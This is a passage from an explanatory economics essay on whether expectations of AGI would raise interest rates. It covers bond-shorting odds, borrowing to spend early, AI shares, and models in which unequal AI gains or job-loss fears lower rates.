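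q is the chance that yields rise in time, not the chance of AGI. Someone who is certain of AGI but thinks there is only a 10% chance that other investors will notice early enough has a q of 10% and should not bet. Someone who thinks AGI is 50% likely, and that other investors would notice in time in half of those cases, has a q of 25% and should bet.

Each objection raises the threshold:

| Assumption | Break-even q |
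|---|---|
| Original example | 17% |
| Risk-averse investor who shorts bonds worth her entire wealth | 21% |
| Gain of $44 instead of $60 | 23% |
| Clients withdraw before the rise in a third of cases | 25% |
| Too little time left, so the gain is worth half as much to her | 33% |
| Client withdrawals and too little time | 50% |

The second row assumes that her satisfaction depends on the logarithm of her wealth. She starts with $100 and ends with either $150 or $90, so she breaks even when q·ln 150 + (1 − q)·ln 90 = ln 100. Risk aversion is the easiest of these problems to solve. If she shorts only a tenth as much, the threshold falls back to 17%, though the smaller position doesn't solve the lack of time.

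The example also overstates the trade's appeal because it leaves out the risk that yields fall. Another commenter warned that a recession might lower them by one or two percentage points. A short seller would then lose 20% to 40% of the position while most of her other investments were also losing money.

### The authors' replies

Chow and colleagues agreed that the trade was risky and that an investor might have to abandon it before prices corrected. They replied that these objections would apply to any trade, since every trade relies on the price correcting eventually. That answers the complaint that the correction might take a long time, but not Jakob's complaint that the profit might arrive too late to be useful, which isn't a problem for someone betting on an undervalued company.

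Defenders of the interest-rate argument replied that anyone who refuses the bet must believe both that AI will become catastrophic almost overnight and that markets are very bad at noticing what is coming. One defender found it strange to imagine accountants losing their jobs to AI while bond traders still suspected nothing. Jakob thought a much less extreme scenario was enough to justify refusing, one in which AGI is ten years away and the world realises it only one to three years beforehand.

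Long-term bonds would lose value as soon as traders expected higher rates, so even Jakob's scenario could produce the full gain. The investor would then have a year or more to use it. Someone who wants a comfortable retirement would get little from that after waiting a decade, but a donor might see it differently. One commenter argued that money to influence AI would be especially valuable if timelines were short, so donors should accept worse odds to have it then. Another argued that money would be more valuable if AGI came late, because there would be more time to solve the alignment problem and more poor people to help.

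### Borrowing and saving less

Chow and colleagues' other suggestion avoids the timing problem. Someone who expects AGI soon can borrow at today's rates and spend the money now, on themselves or on a cause such as AI safety research. Chow and colleagues called spending on a cause "impatient philanthropy". In either case, the borrower benefits even if bond prices never correct, because they have already used the money.

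Few people can get a large unsecured loan that falls due in 15 years or more, because too many borrowers would default. Mortgages and some student loans come closest. Yudkowsky added that donors should borrow only if they had something useful to spend the money on. Saving less requires no lender, but it may not be worth the trouble.

A LessWrong commenter illustrated this with a woman who has $5 million to spend over 50 years, or $100,000 a year. She learns that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five years. With logarithmic utility and an interest rate of zero, her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for the first five years and $91,000 a year after that. This raises her expected utility only from 82.5 to 82.9, about as much as she would gain from spending 3% more every year. If she spent $550,000 a year at first, she would be worse off than if she had changed nothing. The commenter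 concluded that if shifting her spending cost her any interest, she probably wouldn't bother.

The Ramsey rule assumes that people adjust their spending when their expectations change. In the example, the best plan nearly doubles her spending, and if everyone followed it, interest rates would have to rise sharply. But each person would gain so little from adjusting that habit or a small cost could keep most of them from doing it, even if they believed the forecast.

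A few well-informed people can't make up for this by spending more themselves. Jakob put the world's assets at $500 trillion or more and its annual saving at a quarter to a third of GDP, and estimated that something like tens of millions of people would have to save less before interest rates moved. This seems about right, since with world GDP at roughly $100 trillion, ten million people would each have to save $25,000 to $33,000 less a year to reduce total saving by 1%. He concluded that interest rates are closer to a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in the US and Europe than to a poll of the best-informed investors.

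Traders can push up long-term yields before anyone spends more, if they expect consumers to spend more later. But they still have to predict what consumers will do, and the people who borrow or spend because they expect AGI barely affect bond prices.

### AI shares as the better bet

Shulman, who preferred AI shares to bets on interest rates, objected to Jakob's claim that nobody could profit from short timelines. He knew many investors who were buying AI shares, and people who had foreseen the growth of AI had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI. These investors also thought that property might keep its value after AGI, for example because governments that wanted to build AGI would have reason to promise rewards to those who supplied the computing power. Jakob agreed with all of this. He had only meant to show that the bond trade failed under the original post's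 assumptions.

Shares also avoid the feedback problem. Each improvement in AI can raise expected sales, so investors can take profits years before AGI, reinvest them and attract imitators. One commenter compared the 162% that Chow and colleagues had calculated for TTT with Nvidia's shares, which had risen by about 161% in less than a year without borrowed money. The comparison benefits from hindsight. TTT also did well later, gaining more than 60% by the time interest rates reached a 16-year high, although there is little sign that AGI was the cause.

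Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accepted that AI shares might be a good investment, but denied that share prices could reveal much about timelines. They gave four reasons in a companion post, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*. The most important, in their view, was that share prices cannot reflect the risk of unaligned AI. Even aligned AI might not enrich its developers. OpenAI capped its investors' profits at the time, and a government might nationalise a company with such powerful technology. The company that built it might also be privately held, as OpenAI was, and so not appear in any share index.

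Their last reason was that higher interest rates could cancel out the gain in profits. In a standard formula, the price of the whole stock market is P = D/(r − g), where D is this year's dividends, r the interest rate and g the growth rate of dividends. If dividends grow at the same rate as consumption, the Ramsey rule turns this into:

P = D / (ρ + (σ − 1)g)

If σ = 1, growth has no effect on the price. If σ = 2 and ρ = 0.01, a permanent increase in growth from 2% to 30% reduces the price from 33 times dividends to about 3 times. If σ is below 1, faster growth raises the price. Economists disagree about σ, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

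The commenter who had cited Nvidia replied that this applies to the stock market as a whole. Higher interest rates would affect all companies, so a forecaster could compare chipmakers' shares with the rest of the market. Most large chipmakers are publicly traded and hard for private competitors to replace, which also weakens the objection about private companies. But chipmakers' shares would outperform in any future with strong demand for computing, and most such futures don't require AGI.

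## Would AI gains that go to a few people raise interest rates?

Someone who owns shares in AI companies may expect to be rich after AGI, but a truck driver who owns none may expect only to lose his job. The prospect of other people's wealth gives him no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues acknowledged in their original post that if only a Silicon Valley elite expected to be rich next year, everyone else might well keep saving. The objection applies only to aligned AI, because extinction caused by unaligned AI would kill everyone.

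On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Halperin ranked the concentrated-gains objection among the two or three best critiques of the argument. He said that people in San Francisco tend to respond to AI in opposite ways. Some save less, as the argument predicts. His colleague Anton Korinek, an economist, had told an interviewer that he and his wife were putting less into their children's college accounts. Others want to save a lot because the future is so uncertain. Someone who fears losing her job to AI in five years also has good reason to save a lot, even if GDP is growing by 30% a year.

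Chow and colleagues replied that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so if a few people become extremely rich, their wish to spend early will dominate prices. They also argued that the economy could not grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone.

The second reply is plausible but not guaranteed. At 30% growth, the economy doubles about every 2.6 years, and Halperin cited China, where inequality soared while most people became much better off. But if workers started with 60% of all consumption and gained nothing for five years, the economy would be 3.7 times as large and their share would fall to 16%. That shift would be extraordinary, but it is arithmetically possible. Halperin also said that the outcome depends on politics, and that the US had done little for workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil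 Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he hoped that institutions would share out some of the "bonanza", but interest rates depend on whether savers expect them to.

### Workers, owners and one bond

The reply about wealth depends on whether the future rich can borrow. Suppose again that σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, and that the economy has two groups. Workers expect their consumption to stay flat, so the Ramsey rule gives them a rate of 1% + 0% = 1%. Owners of AI companies expect their income to grow by 30%, so they want to borrow at any rate below 31%.

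If owners can borrow freely, they borrow from the workers and bid up the interest rate. Both groups then face the same rate and choose the same consumption growth, which has to equal the growth of the whole economy. If owners start with 10% of all income, the economy grows by 3% and the rate is about 4%. If they start with half, growth is 15% and the rate is about 16%. The rates would be the same if everyone shared the growth equally, so the authors are right in this case.

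Now suppose nobody will lend to the owners against profits they haven't made yet. They can still sell their bonds, but once those are gone, they can't affect the price any further, however rich they expect to be. The workers then hold all the bonds, and the rate stays near 1%.

Actual shareholders are somewhere in between, because they can sell some of their shares or borrow against them. But some of the biggest winners may not have founded their companies yet, so they have no shares to sell or borrow against.

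Fear of job loss lowers the rate further. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will halve her income next year, and otherwise expects no change. With σ = 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her if her income halves. Before allowing for impatience, a dollar next year is therefore worth an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 times as much to her as a dollar today. With impatience of 1% a year, she will want to save at any real rate above 1.01/1.1 − 1, or about −8%.

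Halperin answered that such workers might not set long-term rates. If most people lose their jobs by 2030 and a few people then own nearly everything, those few would determine interest rates from 2030 to 2035. A ten-year bond bought in 2025 covers both those years and the five before them, so with a rate of 1% for the first five years and 31% for the next five, the ten-year rate would be about 15%. But rates would rise this way only if the new rich wanted to spend ahead of their income and could borrow to do so. Halperin granted that if someone like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, captured the gains and saved them all, rates would fall.

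### Personal risk in the Ramsey rule

The November 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues includes a version of the Ramsey rule for incomplete markets, in which people can't insure against every risk or borrow freely. It comes from work by the economist Iván Werning. With σ defined as before, it reads:

r = ρ + σg − γ₁

The new term, γ₁, reflects the personal income risk of the "marginal saver", the person who most wants to save. According to the paper, this risk lowers the interest rate but doesn't change how the rate responds to growth. With σ = 1, each extra percentage point of growth still raises the rate by one point.

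That is true only if γ₁ stays the same when growth rises. Suppose AI raises growth from 2% to 11%. With no personal risk, the interest rate rises from 3% to about 12%. If AI also creates a 10% chance that the marginal saver loses half her income, the rate is about 2%, below the original 3%.

Chow and colleagues also consider models in which personal risk varies with total output. They conclude that higher future consumption still raises rates, "holding all else equal". But AI that raises output by replacing workers would also change workers' risk of losing their jobs. Halperin replied that fast growth has not historically coincided with the kind of personal risk that lowers rates, but he accepted that AI could be different.

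Uncertainty about growth in the economy as a whole can have a similar effect. If consumption growth follows a lognormal distribution, the rule becomes:

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²Var

Var is the variance of growth. With σ = 1, growth would need a standard deviation of about 42 percentage points to cancel a nine-point rise in expected growth. That is enormous by ordinary standards, but perhaps not for a technology that might bring either 30% growth or very little.

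### Why Maresca's two models disagree

Unequal gains could also raise rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households who expect AI to replace all human labour. Productivity growth then jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and the wages that workers used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. How much AI labour a household controls depends on how much capital it owns when the technology arrives:

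lᵢ = (kᵢ/K)^λ / average of (k/K)^λ

Here kᵢ is the household's capital, K is the average, and λ measures how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its capital. If λ = 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more AI labour, and if λ = 2, it gets 21% more.

Maresca took the chance of transformative AI in each year from Cotra's forecasts and from Metaculus. The table shows interest rates in the first year of the model, before the AI arrives:

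| Importance of wealth | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Proportional (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Strong (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

The one-year rate more than triples when wealth affects how much AI labour a household gets, because capital gives its owner a claim on that labour and bonds don't. Each household would like to borrow, buy capital and get ahead of the others. But all households are identical, so none will lend until the interest rate makes up for the AI labour they would give up. In the end no household borrows or gets ahead, and all have saved more than they would have liked, which Maresca compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

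Households in this model start by saving about 80% of output, which he calls extreme. Without the competition for AI labour, they would spend the first 5 to 12 years consuming more than the economy produces. The result also depends heavily on excluding bonds from the wealth that earns a share of AI labour. If bonds counted, households would have no reason to prefer capital to bonds, and the interest rate would stay close to the return on capital, which falls in the model as savings accumulate.

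Maresca's 2026 paper gets the opposite result. According to its abstract in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares, rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall at every maturity, though only modestly, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

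In this model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who depend on wages may see their consumption fall. The Breakdown's newsletter article *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca's explanation that workers without access to risky investments save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". Because they can save only in safe assets, their extra saving pushes the safe rate down.

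People save more in both of Maresca's models. In the first, everyone can buy the capital that will earn the gains from AI, so lenders demand a high rate to hold bonds instead. In the second, the people who most need to save can't buy that capital, so they put their savings in bonds. Maresca wrote that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Neither model closely fits the many households that own some shares but can't buy a stake in a private AI laboratory.

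The second model challenges the interest-rate argument more directly, but its 11% growth is well short of the 30% that Chow and colleagues require, so a defender could reply that it describes a less extreme future. Even at 11% growth, though, the Ramsey rule with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01 gives an interest rate of 12%, so the model still removes a very large signal.

### Losses for the typical investor

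*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote almost entirely from Chen's outline, describes a similar split between the people who gain most and the people who set prices. In its model, the typical investor can buy public shares but can't invest in the private AI companies that gain most from a sudden advance. In the main example, total consumption rises by 50% but her share of it halves, so she consumes 25% less. She pays extra for AI shares as a kind of insurance because they do well when she is worse off.

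The paper prices only shares, but its assumptions also imply a rate for a safe one-year bond. A 1% yearly chance of this advance, with no risk of extinction, lowers that rate by about 2.4 percentage points. If the investor kept her full share, so that her consumption also rose by 50%, the same chance would raise the rate by about 0.9 points. The loss has the larger effect because the investor in the model is strongly risk-averse. A small chance that her consumption falls could therefore lower the rate by more than a somewhat larger chance of sharing in the boom would raise it.

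### Rich households that save their gains

The wealth-weighted reply also assumes that the rich want to spend their gains early, but they may not. The economist Ricardo Caballero has modelled an AI boom in which most of the capital gains go to households that save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of his 2026 paper, these gains increase total saving and lower interest rates, which helps to sustain high share prices and further investment in AI.

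In Caballero's model, rates can fall without anyone becoming poorer, even while nearly everyone expects to consume more. In Maresca's second model, by contrast, they fall because workers fear the future. If Caballero is right, giving the rich more weight in the average further weakens the interest-rate argument.

### Explanations for falling yields

These models could help explain why Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell around AI model releases. In their simple model, if lower expected growth were the whole explanation, expected growth would have to fall by 0.049 percentage points per release, adding up to 1.47 points a year. Changes in uncertainty seem to explain very little. But the calculation assumes complete markets, which Andrews and Farboodi consider implausible, so they turn to Maresca's and Caballero's mechanisms as alternatives.

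Some evidence supports explanations based on who gains from AI. Björkegren found that yields fell around closed-model releases but rose around open ones, which makes sense if investors expect closed models to enrich a few companies and open models to spread the gains. The stock market evidence fits less well, because neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500 showed a clear response to the releases. Caballero's mechanism starts with gains in wealth, so share prices should rise unless most of the gains went to private companies, whereas Maresca's mechanism could work through workers' fears alone.

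The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron have proposed another explanation, which is that good news about AI makes Treasuries safer because it raises expected growth and therefore the US government's tax revenue. Investors would then accept lower yields even if their expectations about their own consumption stayed the same.

Andrews and Farboodi have more evidence on this explanation, and most of it is unfavourable. Credit default swaps pay out if a borrower defaults, so swaps on US government debt should become cheaper as that debt becomes safer. The price of five-year swaps showed no strong pattern around the releases, even though five-year Treasury yields fell. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the releases that signalled faster progress. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened, but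 it didn't. This comparison isn't conclusive, because AI news may also have made some of the companies safer.

*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the asset manager PIMCO, uses a Federal Reserve staff model to break down the fall in long-term yields around AI model releases. It attributes about half of the fall to a lower term premium, the extra yield that investors want for holding long-term bonds instead of a series of short-term ones. That half could reflect stronger demand for safe assets, so it needn't mean that investors expect slower growth. This estimate doesn't show whether the demand comes from anxious workers or rich savers.

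### If extra money stays valuable

Chow and colleagues acknowledge other exceptions, which could matter even if everyone shared in the gains. If an extra dollar matters just as much to people after AGI has made them richer, they have no reason to save less in anticipation of aligned AI, though the risk of extinction would still raise rates.

One such case is an extreme form of what economists call external habits, in which people care only about how their consumption compares with the average. If AI made everyone richer at the same pace, nobody would feel richer and rates wouldn't move. The authors reply that rates would still rise if people cared even partly about their own standard of living. Unequal gains would make this exception more serious, because workers who expected to fall behind the average would have reason to save more.

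Consumers might also be too short-sighted to react to AGI before it arrives. Chow and colleagues accept that rates wouldn't move if everyone were this short-sighted, but argue that forward-looking financial markets could still price in AGI.

New goods are a harder problem. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker's argument that growth brings better products as well as more of the same ones. If a dollar will buy something much better in the future, people may save more, and rates could fall. The November 2023 paper cites work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep extra money valuable however much consumption grows. On the podcast, Halperin used Trammell's example of a member of Genghis Khan's horde, who could do little with extra money except buy another horse.

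Halperin also counted this among the best arguments against his thesis, but gave two reasons for doubting it. New goods have always been part of economic growth, yet faster growth has coincided with higher interest rates. And in an economy growing by 30% a year, he expected to be rich enough to afford something like life extension without having saved for it.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because he knew of no good estimate of how much past growth came from new goods and thought it "extremely plausible" that AI would produce more of them. The second applies only to people who share in the growth. A worker who expects AI to bring life-extending medicine but not to raise her income would have to start saving for it now.
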